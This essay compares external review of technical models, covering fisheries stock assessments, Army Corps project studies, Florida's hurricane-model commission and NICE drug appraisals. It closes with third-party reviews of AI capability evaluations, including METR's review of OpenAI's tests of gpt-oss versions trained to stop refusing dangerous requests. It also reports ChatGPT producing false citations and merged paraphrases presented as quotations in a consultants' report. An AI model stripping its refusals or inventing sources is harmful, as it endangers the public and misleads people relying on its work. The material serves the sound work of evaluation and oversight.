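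A reviewer who starts after the analysts have finished can't change the model. ICCAT's scientists assessed Atlantic bigeye tuna in 2018, and Fernández reviewed their work by correspondence because she could not attend the assessment meeting. Her report, *External Review of ICCAT Bigeye Tuna Stock Assessment* (2019), supported the work and agreed with its conclusion that the stock was probably too small and the fishing rate too high.

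Fernández used the code and input files as well as the reports. The main model divided the catch among 15 fleets, each with its own curve for the sizes of fish it caught. For one fleet, the written report named a different type of curve from the one in the input file. For another, the model estimated a curve although there were no length data for that fleet, and most of the estimates landed near the middle of the range the analysts had allowed. A third fleet's curve was fixed for all years before 2008 without explanation. Fernández could only note these points for next time. She also could not comment on the full projections from the main model, because the analysts had not finished them when she wrote her review in early September. She thought attending the meeting would have made the review faster and easier, although working by correspondence gave her more time to think.

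### Why many recommendations lapse

Fernández's list contains seven recommendations, two of them specific enough for someone to check later. She wanted an index of young bigeye, because some of the main fleets catch mostly juveniles and the model's only index covered adults. She also wanted proof that the adult index worked. It combined the catch rates of longline boats from Japan, the United States, Korea and Chinese Taipei, and the analysts had used the mix of species in each boat's catch to work out when it was targeting bigeye. A growing share of bigeye in the catch could mean that boats were targeting them more or that there were more bigeye in the sea, so Fernández suggested simulations to test whether the method could tell the difference. This mattered because the index largely determined the assessment's result.

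Most of her other recommendations are to continue or improve work already under way, such as collecting catch data and tagging fish, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to carry them out. Her list also overlapped heavily with the working group's own, so even if a later assessment included an index of young bigeye, that would not show that the review was responsible.

The 2018 assessment had itself taken up some older advice, but carrying out a recommendation does not guarantee a better assessment. The analysts gave every area of ocean equal weight in the new index, which Fernández noted was in line with previous recommendations. They had also replaced the separate national indices of the 2015 assessment with the combined one. She called this a useful advance in principle, but the change also created the problem she most wanted them to investigate.

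No fisheries body seems to publish how many review recommendations its analysts carry out, but some of the reasons recommendations lapse are clear. ICCAT need not follow an outside reviewer's advice, and the Northeast's analysts have to respond only to the most recent review. An update assessment keeps the approved method, so a recommendation to change the method must wait for the next benchmark assessment. The wait can be long. For vermilion rockfish, 16 years passed between one review and the next.

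Many recommendations also call for new data, which analysis alone can't supply. In July 2024, a panel reviewed the data on Guam bottomfish before anyone had built the next benchmark model. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *153rd Meeting of the Scientific and Statistical Committee* (2024) records that 11 of the 13 species had adequate data and that government scientists planned to work on the panel's recommendations. The scientists also suggested delaying the benchmark until a new survey was running. Trials of the survey had so far consisted of 30 camera deployments and some test fishing that caught 82 fish. The benchmark was due by 2027. Reviewing the data this early gives the analysts up to three years to respond, but a new survey may still produce only a short data series by then.

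A commissioner can prevent some of this by having the panel state, for each recommendation, who should carry it out, what it needs and what result would complete it. "Improve the longline index" then becomes "simulate boats that switch target species, and report whether the method detects the switch". The analysts can still decline, but they have to give a reason.

### What changed at the Army Corps of Engineers

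The best count of recommendations comes from outside fisheries. The US Army Corps of Engineers plans flood defenses, harbors and wetland restoration. In 2007, after several investigations found serious errors in the Corps's studies, Congress required outside review for certain projects. A contractor chooses a panel of experts, who examine the economic, engineering and environmental models behind a proposed project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later examined what the reviews had achieved. Its report, *Army Corps of Engineers* (2012), covers all 49 project studies reviewed by January 2012.

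The contracts cost about $9 million, or roughly $180,000 per study. Staff time added between $20,000 and $101,000 per review in the four districts that could estimate it. Arranging a review, carrying it out and responding to the panel generally took about a year, though some of that time overlapped with other work on the study.

The Corps had published final responses for only 17 of the 49 studies. In these, it adopted 231 of the panels' 274 recommendations (84 percent), adopted 31 in part and rejected 12. Most of the recommendations were easy to accept, since 201 of them asked the Corps to add something to its report, clarify it or cover an issue more fully. Across all the completed reviews, only 77 of 910 recommendations identified a problem with the economic, engineering or environmental analysis. Some district officials also said that headquarters had pressed them to accept recommendations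 that were burdensome and would not affect the outcome. GAO did not judge whether the recommendations were good or whether the Corps had answered them adequately.

Officials and panel members agreed that the reviews had improved the reports, but the officials GAO interviewed knew of no study whose outcome had changed because of a review. GAO found four cases in which the Corps had revised part of an analysis in response to reviewers' criticism, and the Corps did not indicate in any of them that its decision would change. In one, a plan to restore islands in Chesapeake Bay, the new analysis strengthened the case for the design the Corps already preferred.

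They gave two explanations. Headquarters officials said the Corps' internal reviews were finding the same problems. If so, the outside panels were partly duplicating work, though an agency might be expected to say this about its own checks. The other explanation was that a panel usually began work after the Corps had chosen its preferred design, while the public was commenting on the draft report. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a panel thought a rejected flood-control design might work better than the chosen one and recommended a closer look. The Corps declined, saying its original comparison was sound.

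In the American River study in California, by contrast, the Corps started the review before it had compared the options, because the project was complex and it wanted outside help in defining the problem. The panel suggested three changes to the analyses and the calibration of the models, and the Corps had time to make them before choosing a design. GAO does not report whether the Corps chose a different design as a result. This is one case, and managers who arrange an early review may also be most willing to listen. But a panel can hardly influence a choice its client has already made, and a panel that reviews an AI evaluation after the developer has fixed the release date would be in much the same position as the Cedar Rapids panel.

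Early review also has drawbacks. Reviewers have less finished analysis to examine, and Corps officials doubted they could keep the same panel together until the end of a study. They had generally scheduled reviews late to avoid delaying projects. A commissioner with enough money could hold a short review of the data and methods at the start and a longer one when the results are ready.

GAO keeps a public record of what happens to its recommendations, and its page for this study covers all three. The Corps began recording the legal basis and criteria for each review, and it introduced a questionnaire about contractors' conflicts of interest. It did not adopt the remaining recommendation, which included starting reviews earlier and concentrating on larger projects. Congress partly achieved the latter in 2014 by raising the cost threshold for mandatory review from $45 million to $200 million.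 The Corps therefore carried out the two recommendations that required new paperwork but not the one that would have changed how it ran its studies. Fisheries agencies could keep a similar record at little cost.

The Corps figures probably understate how much a fisheries review can change a decision, because a US panel normally reports before the SSC recommends a catch limit. Neither the Corps figures nor the fisheries cases include the mistakes analysts avoid because they know outsiders will read their work. That effect could be large, but measuring it would require comparing similar studies done with and without the prospect of review.

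### Gulf of Maine cod

Two reviewed assessments of the same stock can differ widely, as they did for Gulf of Maine cod. In 2008, an independent panel accepted an assessment that estimated the 2007 spawning stock at about 34,000 tonnes. The assessment found that fishing was too heavy, but that the stock was not overfished and would likely recover by 2014. In late 2011, another independent panel reviewed the next full assessment, which estimated the 2010 spawning stock at about 12,000 tonnes, around a fifth of the target, and found that the stock could not recover by 2014 even if all fishing stopped.

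Part of the cod's apparent decline over three years came from an error in the 2008 assessment, which had greatly overestimated the number of cod born in 2005. Those fish had accounted for much of the expected recovery. Fishers and politicians objected to the new result, and government scientists carried out another full assessment within a year. The panel that reviewed it in December 2012 accepted two models with different assumptions about natural mortality, both of which showed an overfished stock. For 2013, managers cut the acceptable biological catch by 77 percent, to 1,550 tonnes. An update in 2014 put the stock at 3 or 4 percent of its target.

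The 2008 panel approved a badly wrong estimate, but a better panel might not have caught the error. Data on young fish are always thin because the fish have appeared in only a few surveys and have barely entered the catch, and it took more years of data to expose the mistake. Even without knowing the correct estimate, the panel could have asked how the forecast would change if the 2005 group turned out to be only average. From the answer, managers would have learned how much depended on those fish.

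The case also doesn't show that review is useless. It is well known because the result was so bad, and cases where a panel prevented a similar error get much less attention.

### Comparing old estimates with later ones

Because the true number of fish is unknown, researchers can only check an assessment against later assessments of the same stock. Ralston, Punt and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, measured how much biomass estimates varied between assessments, and the Pacific council based its earlier sigma of 0.36 on the result. At that sigma, an estimate one standard deviation too high is about 43 percent above the median. *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) points out that this method counts only the error in the latest year's biomass, so it can understate the uncertainty in the overfishing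 limit. Comparing the overfishing limits directly avoids the problem. Bi, Collier and Mann, in *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments?*, also compared assessments of the same stocks, because managers had little evidence on how large their safety margins should be.

Errors can vary widely and still average zero, and earlier comparisons of successive assessments found no sign of bias. A larger study reached a different conclusion. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks and compared the biomass that each older assessment reported for its final year with the most recent assessment's estimate for the same year. They divided each biomass by the stock's highest estimated level so that they could compare stocks of different sizes.

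By this measure, the older assessments had overestimated 152 of the 230 stocks, or 66 percent, and the average overestimate across all stocks was 11.5 percent. Individual errors were often much larger, and about one in 12 assessments had put the stock at more than twice the latest estimate. Half of the older estimates were less than 0.90 times or more than 1.32 times the later figure. If Gray Bank is typical and its historical peak stays the same, there is an even chance that scientists will eventually revise the 10,000 tonnes to less than 7,600 or more than 11,100.

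An average bias of this size could use up a council's safety margin. Biomass alone, without the division by the historical peak, was 9.8 percent too high on average. If the true overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes, an assessment with that error would put it at 1,098. With a sigma of 0.5, the acceptable biological catch would be:

$$1{,}098 \times 0.939 \approx 1{,}031 \text{ tonnes} \qquad (P^* = 45\%)$$

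$$1{,}098 \times 0.881 \approx 967 \text{ tonnes} \qquad (P^* = 40\%)$$

The council that accepted a 45 percent risk would allow slightly too much fishing in a typical case, and the more cautious council would have only 33 tonnes to spare.

Edgar and colleagues' most worrying result is the "phantom recoveries" of overfished stocks, which they defined as those below 40 percent of their historical peak. Older assessments often showed these stocks starting to recover in the last years they covered, but the recovery disappeared from later assessments. In their statistical model, after 14 years of hindsight, an old estimate for a collapsed stock was about twice the latest one, while the estimate for a stock at its historical peak was about a fifth too low. They found no evidence that recent assessments were less biased.

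Some of this contrast could appear even if the assessments were unbiased. Suppose that 100 stocks are all at 40 percent of their peak, and that every assessment puts a stock at either 30 or 50 percent with equal probability. If a researcher selects the 50 stocks that the latest assessment puts at 30 percent, their older estimates will average 40, and the older assessments will seem to have been a third too high. The other 50 stocks will seem to have been underestimated by a fifth. The pattern arises because sorting groups together stocks whose latest estimates are wrong in the same direction. As a partial check, Edgar and colleagues classified the stocks by their condition five years earlier, and the results changed little. This makes sorting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an assessment that is too low for one year is often too low for neighboring years as well.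 Sorting can't explain the average overestimate across all 230 stocks.

The study also treats the latest assessment as the best available approximation to the truth. This is reasonable because the latest assessment draws on the most data, but old and new assessments may share an error. The authors acknowledge that the 230 stocks were also better documented and managed than most.

*Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary by Froese and Pauly (2024) published alongside the study, supported its conclusions. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, was less impressed, and said in an article carried by Saving Seafood (2024) that many of the practices the study recommended were already in place. Edgar and colleagues accept that this is true in some regions, so the disagreement is partly about how widely managers follow these practices. Hilborn's comment does not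 address the size of the bias.

Edgar and colleagues tested seven possible influences on the bias, including the stock's condition, its commercial value, the length of the data series and the warming of the sea. They did not test external review, so their study can't show whether review reduces or increases the bias. They do recommend an independent "red team" that would be encouraged to develop pessimistic scenarios, which could reveal risks that the main analysts had missed. But if managers used the red team's figures as their estimate, they would be replacing one bias with another.

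An agency could measure the effect of review fairly cheaply by keeping the estimates from before and after every review and counting how often the review moved the estimate closer to a later assessment's figure. A review would count if, for example, the Gray Bank analysts brought an estimate of 10,000 tonnes to the panel and left with 7,500, and a later assessment put that year's stock at 7,000. The count could mislead, because the next team usually starts from the model that the panel approved, and its estimate may agree with the panel's for that reason alone. A later assessment with a new survey or a different type of model would make a fairer test. Comparing reviewed assessments with unreviewed ones would be a worse test, since agencies send the newest and most difficult work to review.

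### What people in the Pacific process think of it

Remington and colleagues, consultants at Lynker Corporation, interviewed or held focus groups with nearly 40 people for their 2026 evaluation of the Pacific council's review process. Participants included council members, staff, assessment scientists and industry representatives. The consultants also read documents and observed meetings. They judged the process rigorous and credible, but strained by growing workloads, limited staff and tight deadlines. Participants also complained that an issue settled by a review panel could come up again before the SSC and then before the management bodies, with little time to deal with it.

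Interviews are good evidence that people are tired of repeating themselves, but much weaker evidence that the science is sound, especially when some interviewees produce or depend on it. They also can't show whether a second review is a waste of time. One such review, by the SSC, stopped the council from basing catch limits on a vermilion rockfish model that the panel had been willing to accept.

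The consultants compiled the reference list for the first version of the evaluation with the help of ChatGPT, and it contained five false or inaccurate citations. Four of these did not appear in the text, and the fifth supported nothing important. The consultants withdrew that version and issued a corrected one in May, with an account of how they had used AI. They had also used ChatGPT to identify initial themes and find quotations in the transcripts. Several passages printed as quotations were paraphrases, some of which probably combined the views of several people.

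The altered quotations are more damaging than the false references because the participants' words are the data in an interview study. The consultants acknowledged that AI summaries can make varied opinions look like a consensus, which is a serious risk in a report about what participants agree on. They said they had checked the themes themselves, corrected or removed the quotations, and added an appendix linking each recommendation to its evidence.

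The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on Stock Assessment Process Review* (2026) sets out the committee's June response to the evaluation. The committee had not been asked to judge the evaluation's quality, but it said it still lacked confidence in the evaluation's report and conclusions. It objected that the interviewees were not a representative sample, that quality control had been inadequate and that the methods of analysis were unclear.

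The committee nevertheless worked through council staff's table of proposed actions and drew on its members' experience to choose priorities. One was a written protocol for when the SSC should review something again. Under this protocol, a change in the annual catch limit would not by itself trigger another review, and the criteria for new data would be explicit. The committee wanted to remain free to reopen a question when appropriate. It warned that splitting panel meetings into several stages, another idea under discussion, could add to the repetition. It also suggested sorting public requests for new model runs into those analysts could act on immediately and those that belonged in future research.

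The council may well adopt several of these measures. Judged by the number of recommendations carried out, the evaluation would then be a success, even though the council's own scientists did not trust it.

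## Reviewing models that their owners keep secret

Fisheries panels usually have good access to a model because a public agency owns it. A company that sells the use of its model has good reason to refuse reviewers the same access. Yet outside experts have reviewed commercial hurricane models in Florida since the 1990s, and academic groups in England examine the confidential models that drug companies use to justify their prices. In both systems, reviewers see far more of the models than the public does.

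A hurricane loss model simulates tens of thousands of years of storms, estimates the wind at each insured building, and works out the damage and the resulting claims. Its main result is the loss cost, the average yearly loss per $1,000 of insured value. If one model estimates a loss cost of $4 for a house and another estimates $6, the expected hurricane losses on $300,000 of cover are $1,200 a year under the first model and $1,800 under the second. The insurer passes that difference on in the premium, and the homeowner has no way to check it.

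In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge such models. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out its current procedure.

### Why companies submit their models

The companies worry more about their competitors than about the state. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019), if all of a model's internal details were public, anyone could copy it and its owner would lose the model's whole value. Florida's open-government laws made this a risk, since they normally let anyone attend a public body's meetings and read its records. In its first decade, the commission questioned companies in public about the parts they were willing to disclose and sent a team of experts to the companies' offices to examine the rest, so the commissioners had to rely on the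 team's account of the secret parts.

In 2005 the legislature created an exemption, which it made permanent in 2019. It covers trade secrets used to design and build a model, and only the part of a meeting that deals with them. The commission must record that part, but the recording is also secret. Anyone who misuses what they learn may have to pay damages and can face a felony charge.

The exemption removes a reason to refuse a review, and Florida's rule on insurance rates gives companies a reason to agree to one. Under the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), an insurer that asks the state to approve its rates must base its hurricane losses on methods or models the commission has accepted, and it may not adjust those methods or models. It can use a model for only 120 days after the acceptance expires. A modeling company that skips the review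 therefore loses its Florida customers for rate filings.

Acceptance also helps sell models outside Florida. TWIA, which insures property on the Texas coast against wind, cited the Florida commission's approval when explaining its rate calculations (TWIA 2026). The approval supports Texas rates less than it appears to, because the commission accepts a specific version of a model for use in Florida.

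### From published standards to a vote

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38, covering meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations, software and general matters such as staff qualifications. Companies had until the start of November 2026, a year after publication, to submit a model under them.

The submission must explain how the model meets each standard. Every company must also report results for the same cases, which the commission specifies. One set of these cases contains a wooden house built in 1989 and insured for $100,000, with deductibles from zero to $10,000. The insurer's expected loss should fall as the deductible rises, and a reviewer can check that without knowing anything about the code. Companies may withhold certain forms as trade secrets until the experts visit.

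In January 2027 the commission will meet to go through the submissions and list their deficiencies, such as unanswered questions. A company that misses the deadline for correcting them drops out and must wait for the next revision of the standards.

The commission's Professional Team then visits the company. The State Board of Administration, which houses the commission, hires the team's members for their expertise in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. The team sends its questions in advance. On site, it can examine the source code, insurance claims and engineering data, and it supervises live runs of the model. The commission wants live runs because a company could otherwise recalibrate its model to produce good-looking results. If a model has passed before, the team concentrates on what has changed but also checks selected parts that have not,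 which gives it some chance of finding an old error. In the Northeast, reviewers could miss such an error in a fish stock assessment that has not changed.

The team may tell a company that its model fails a standard, but may not tell it how to fix the model. The company can correct the problem during the visit, ask for another visit, withdraw, or argue its case before the commission.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Structure* also bars commissioners, team members and companies from contacting one another directly about a review, except during visits and a few other arranged occasions. Messages go through the Board's staff. A commissioner may observe a visit and question the company separately, but team members may not discuss trade secrets with commissioners. Before leaving, everyone deletes the secret files from their computers, and the company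 removes any pages of notes that reveal its secrets. The company can also strike secrets from the team's draft report. If the team disagrees that something is secret, the deleted text goes into a sealed envelope, which staff open at the commission's closed session.

| Material | Professional Team | Commissioners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written submission | Yes | Yes | Yes, without trade secrets |
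| Source code and claims data | On site | What the company shows them on a visit or in closed session | No |
| Trade-secret forms | On site | In closed session | No |
| Team's report | Writes it | Yes | Yes, without trade secrets |
| Vote | Attends | Yes | Open meeting, with a transcript |

At the closed session, the company presents its secret material and answers questions. It hands out numbered copies and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves the room. The commissioners may not vote at this session, so they return to the public meeting. There the company explains how its model meets each standard, and the commissioners vote by roll call. A model must win a majority on every standard to pass, and the company has 30 days to appeal if it fails.

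Acceptance under the 2025 standards expires on November 1, 2029. Until then, the company must report any difference between the accepted model and the one its clients use, so that it can't pass the review with one model and sell another. Suppose the company finds a bug, and the fix raises the loss cost in one ZIP code from $5.00 to $5.06. Because the change is more than 1 percent, the commission immediately suspends the model's acceptance and gives the company 60 days to correct the problem.

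### The review of Verisk's model in 2025

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) describes a visit to Verisk, whose models have passed under every edition of the standards since 1996. Five experts and an observer met nearly 50 people from the company, and two commissioners also attended.

The commission had listed three deficiencies in January, including missing analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael, and Verisk had corrected them. Days before the visit, Verisk also replaced four forms because it had completed them with the wrong set of historical storms. The new model's average loss cost for the state was 8.1 percent higher than the previous model's. The increase came from Verisk's own updates, mainly the addition of recent storms, and not from the review.

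The hardest question was about how the model calculates wind near the ground. It applies several adjustments in sequence, and their order can affect the result. (Adding 10 to 100 and then halving gives 55, but halving first gives 60.) The team read the source code and confirmed that it followed the order in Verisk's documentation. This showed that Verisk had programmed its method correctly, but it didn't test whether the method was right.

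The members could not agree by the end of the four-day visit, so they continued online a week later. Verisk's material included a comparison with about 1,900 wind observations from 39 storms, in which the alternative order gave higher winds and matched the observations less well. This is good evidence for Verisk's choice, although errors elsewhere in the calculation could have favored one order over the other. The team still disagreed, but it marked the standard as verified, recorded the split and asked Verisk to explain its approach in the closed session. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) lists the model as accepted on June 12.

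The visit was worthwhile because it let the team check the code against the documentation, which no written submission could have done. But the commission accepted the same version that Verisk had submitted, and the main recorded corrections were to paperwork. Verisk had not changed the meteorological part since its last acceptance, so an earlier review had already passed the calculation that now divided the team. The public can learn that the experts disagreed, but not what persuaded the commissioners.

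One review can't show how often the process improves a model. As with the Army Corps reviews, the record also leaves out any errors fixed beforehand.

### How far accepted models disagree

Models that pass the same standards can still produce different loss estimates. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers after large hurricanes, combines the estimates from six accepted models. Its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) ranks the models' expected losses from lowest to highest and gives them weights of 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent. If the models estimated yearly losses of $60, $80, $95, $105, $130 and $190 million, the weighted result would be $104 million, compared with a plain average of $110 million. The real figures for each model are confidential, so an outsider can't tell how much the weights change the result.

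The weights protect the fund from a single extreme model, but using them assumes that the truth probably lies near the middle. If five companies shared a mistake and the sixth had corrected it, the best model might get a weight of only 5 percent. A Florida Senate bill, *SB 1448* (2026), proposed that the fund average the results of all accepted models instead.

The models' estimates also do not always change in the same direction. Between the 2025 and 2026 calculations, expected losses fell in three of the models and rose in Verisk's. The fund also dropped one company's model and added two others. After allowing for changes in the insured buildings, its advisers found that the new set of models had raised expected losses. The choice of models can therefore affect prices, even though every candidate has passed the review.

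The commission is not set up to explain such differences. It reviews each model independently, and team members may not discuss other companies' models during a visit. They must verify information and compliance, but they have no duty to judge whether a model is appropriate. The commission's legal task is to find models "accurate or reliable", but it defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, so an insurer that reads "accurate" in the ordinary sense will expect too much. The law doesn't specify which accepted model an insurer must use, so an insurer could compare several and choose the one whose rates it prefers. That choice could bias the rates, much as selective re-examination can bias catch limits.

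The commission's membership is another weakness. One of its 12 seats belongs to an actuary from a large insurer. Its rules treat general conflicts of interest as unavoidable and bar a member from voting only if the member or someone close to them stands to gain or lose directly. The commission needs seven members to hold a vote, and in November 2025 it had exactly seven. The vacant seats included those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems, who are best able to question the Professional Team's conclusions. The closed session doesn't need a quorum, so a commissioner could vote on a model without having heard its secret part.

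### A public model for comparison

Florida has also paid for its own hurricane model, which the legislature commissioned in 2001 during a controversy over private models (PropertyCasualty360, *Public Hurricane Model Online*, 2006). Florida International University built it and still runs it, mainly for the state's insurance regulator. The model had cost $2.7 million by 2006 (Insurance Journal, 2006).

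A public model needs claims data, which insurers hold and might not want to share. The Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* requires them to supply data on losses and insured property within 30 days of a written request. The public model goes through the same review as the commercial ones, and insurers may use it for a fee that covers its running costs. More than 30 insurance industry clients have done so since 2009, according to Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model Version 8.3* (2025).

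Florida International University's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the university's openness with the "black boxes" of commercial companies. The university publishes its assumptions, equations and algorithms but withholds the source code to protect its integrity. Outsiders can criticize the method but can't check that the program follows it, a check the Professional Team could make at Verisk.

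The regulator can use the public model to question an insurer's request. If the insurer's chosen model estimates expected losses in a county 40 percent higher than the public model does, the regulator can ask why and compare the answer with published equations. The difference alone doesn't show which model is wrong. The university reports that its model ranked third of six in statewide losses in 2025, which shows only that it is not an outlier.

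Comparisons with actual claims are better evidence. For Hurricane Wilma in 2005, the public model estimated losses of $7.05 billion, close to a later estimate of $6.90 billion from the industry's claims, while private estimates ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. These figures come from a statement by the regulator, which paid for the public model, in Colodny Fass' *Information from Florida Office of Insurance Regulation re Public Hurricane Model 4/12/06* (2006). The comparison covers only one storm, and the private companies published their estimates in late October, just after it, while the public estimate came in November, when more was known.

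The university has since compared modeled and actual losses for several hurricanes and insurers and found a correlation of 0.965. Doubling every modeled loss would leave the correlation unchanged, so a second measure, which also penalizes errors in scale, is more informative. It was 0.916, still a close match. The university reports 66 observations, but its main significance test has 75 degrees of freedom, which would require 76 pairs. The discrepancy may be harmless, and an outsider could notice it only because the university published the details. The most convincing test would compare the model with claims that weren't used to build it.

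### Drug companies' models in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. A company with a new drug submits a model that estimates the drug's cost per additional year of healthy life. The company has a strong reason to cooperate because the health service must normally pay for drugs that NICE recommends.

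The company sends written evidence and a working copy of the model, usually a spreadsheet, with its formulas open to inspection. An external assessment group, typically a university team with public funding, can then trace the calculations, correct them and try different assumptions on its own computers. It sends questions to the company through NICE. The group reports to the committee that makes the recommendation, and NICE publishes the report with confidential figures blacked out.

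Suppose the company's model gives £24,000 for each year of healthy life. The group finds that a formula leaves out the cost of the drug after two years, although patients keep taking it, and the corrected figure is £31,000. The group then assumes that the benefit lasts ten years, instead of for life as the company assumed, and gets £42,000. Because the committee sees the effect of each change, it can accept the correction and reject the new assumption.

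Reviewers can do much more with a working copy of a model than with a read-only one. NICE itself once withheld a working copy, giving the drug company Eisai only a read-only version of a model that a university group had built to assess Alzheimer's drugs. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair, because Eisai needed to run the model with other inputs to comment on it properly.

Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues counted the reported errors in all 41 single-drug appraisals that NICE completed in 2017 (*Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models submitted by the company for NICE technology appraisals*, 2020). Only two had no errors, 19 had one to four, 16 had five to nine, and four had more than ten. Copying mistakes and faulty logic were the most common. The companies had checked every model in some way before submitting it, so their own checks were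 not enough.

The count is less informative about how errors affected decisions. In eight appraisals, errors were prominent enough to appear in NICE's final document, and NICE recommended the drug in all eight. Some of those errors may have been too small to matter, and a recommendation can depend on a lower price or cover fewer patients than the company wanted. The count also depends on how hard each group looked for errors.

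### What a review of a secret model requires

Both systems depend on a buyer or regulator that will not act on an unreviewed model. A Florida insurer can't base its rates on one, and a drug company that refuses to share its model risks losing its largest customer in England. Confidentiality rules make cooperation safer for owners but would probably achieve little without that pressure.

The reviewers must also be able to work with the model itself. In Florida they direct live runs and read the code, and in England they change the formulas. From a written description alone, reviewers could not have told whether Verisk's program followed its documentation, and they would have missed many of the spreadsheet errors. The owner does not choose the reviewers or pay them directly, and it knows the criteria before it submits the model.

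Secrecy must be limited to particular items, and someone other than the owner must be able to examine them. Florida's sealed envelope is useful because it lets a company keep a disputed passage from the public but not from the commissioners. NICE blacks out figures and publishes the surrounding argument. In both cases an outsider can see what the reviewers examined and concluded, but can't always tell whether the reviewers were right.

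The two systems differ most in whether the model leaves the company. Florida's reviewers examine it on site, which suits an owner who mainly fears that a competitor will copy it. But they have only a few days, and they judge whether the model complies. England's reviewers take a copy away and produce a different estimate. The English arrangement is usually more useful to someone deciding how much to pay or how much risk to accept. If the owner won't let a copy leave the building, whoever commissions the review can still ask for longer visits and for the report to include the reviewers' own runs.

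## External reviews of AI capability evaluations so far

The AI developers in the published reviews chose to commission them, decided what the reviewers could see and usually had some control over what the reviewers published. These developers did not face the kind of pressure that Florida puts on hurricane modelers. Many of the reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updates* lists six reviews of developers' own work between October 2025 and November 2026, one for OpenAI and five for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

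### Reviewing a test and running a new one

An outsider can examine a test that the developer has already run, or run a different one. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates these jobs. It describes what the Forum's members do or have considered, not a standard they must meet. The table applies the paper's types of assessment to the invented developer. This developer will add safeguards once its model can break into 20 of 40 practice networks, and its first team counted 13 that the model could break into.

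| Type of assessment | What the outsider does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the first team's test with the same prompt and scoring | A badly designed test, which will give the same poor answer again |
| Methodology review | Reads the test plan and asks why the model got a plain prompt and one attempt | Mistakes made while running the test |
| Holistic review | Asks whether 13 break-ins justify releasing the model without more safeguards | Errors in results that the reviewer takes as given |
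| Robustness assessment | Tests the model with methods of the outsider's own choosing | Faults in the developer's own test |
| Supplementation | Builds a specialized test that the developer lacks the skill or staff to build | The soundness of the developer's other claims |

The Frontier Model Forum groups replication, methodology review and holistic review together as confirmation, because all three start from the developer's work. It suggests replicating results that are surprising or close to a threshold. Replication can be expensive, and a developer may be unwilling to share the necessary software. Results also vary by chance. If the model has a one-in-three chance of breaking into each network, identical tests could easily give 10 successes one day and 16 the next, so a single rerun would do little to confirm or refute the first result.

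A methodology review takes fewer resources and resembles a fisheries desk review. The Frontier Model Forum considers it most useful early, while the developer can still change the test.

### The question OpenAI put to METR

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download and modify. A developer can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards to it after release, so OpenAI wanted to know what malicious users could do with the larger model. Its staff trained versions of that model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to perform better in biology and computer security. They then tested whether these versions reached "High", the capability threshold at which OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards.

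METR reviewed the methods behind these experiments before the release. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations had to improve elicitation or add tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI staff to carry out in 14 business days with data they could obtain. These limits would have excluded even a good proposal to spend two months collecting new laboratory data.

The scope of METR's review also excluded the model's overall abilities and whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI asked whether its reasons for choosing its thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid or what might happen if a company with more money than the assumed attacker retrained the model and released the result. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards, and METR made one recommendation about them. US fisheries guidelines avoid this kind of confusion by forbidding changes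 to the terms of reference during a review.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model that it had modified in the same way. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a one-hour session, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The main experiments, on gpt-oss-120b, came later, so OpenAI could still change them in response to the reviews. The Army Corps panel at Cedar Rapids never had such a chance to influence the work it reviewed. But the reviewers could not tell from the o4-mini transcripts whether OpenAI would run the later tests properly.

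### What happened to the 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on safeguards and three requests for other information. It marked six of them as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, as METR describes it |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory procedures | Corrected the test and reran every model |
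| Train the modified model on material closer to that test | Added such material |
| Show how biology and security scores change with more computing effort | Published this for one evaluation |
| State what resources a low-budget attacker would have | Defined them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from inability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for "High" and explain the role of ProtocolQA | Explained the role of the test but did not publish the criteria |

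The work on ProtocolQA may have been the most important. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but ProtocolQA, one of four, so a model's score on that test could decide its classification. The old version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent on the corrected version. The correction lowered the scores, which suited the developer, but the extra training material should have raised them if it had any effect. Asking for both the correction and the extra training was a fair way to examine a result near a threshold.

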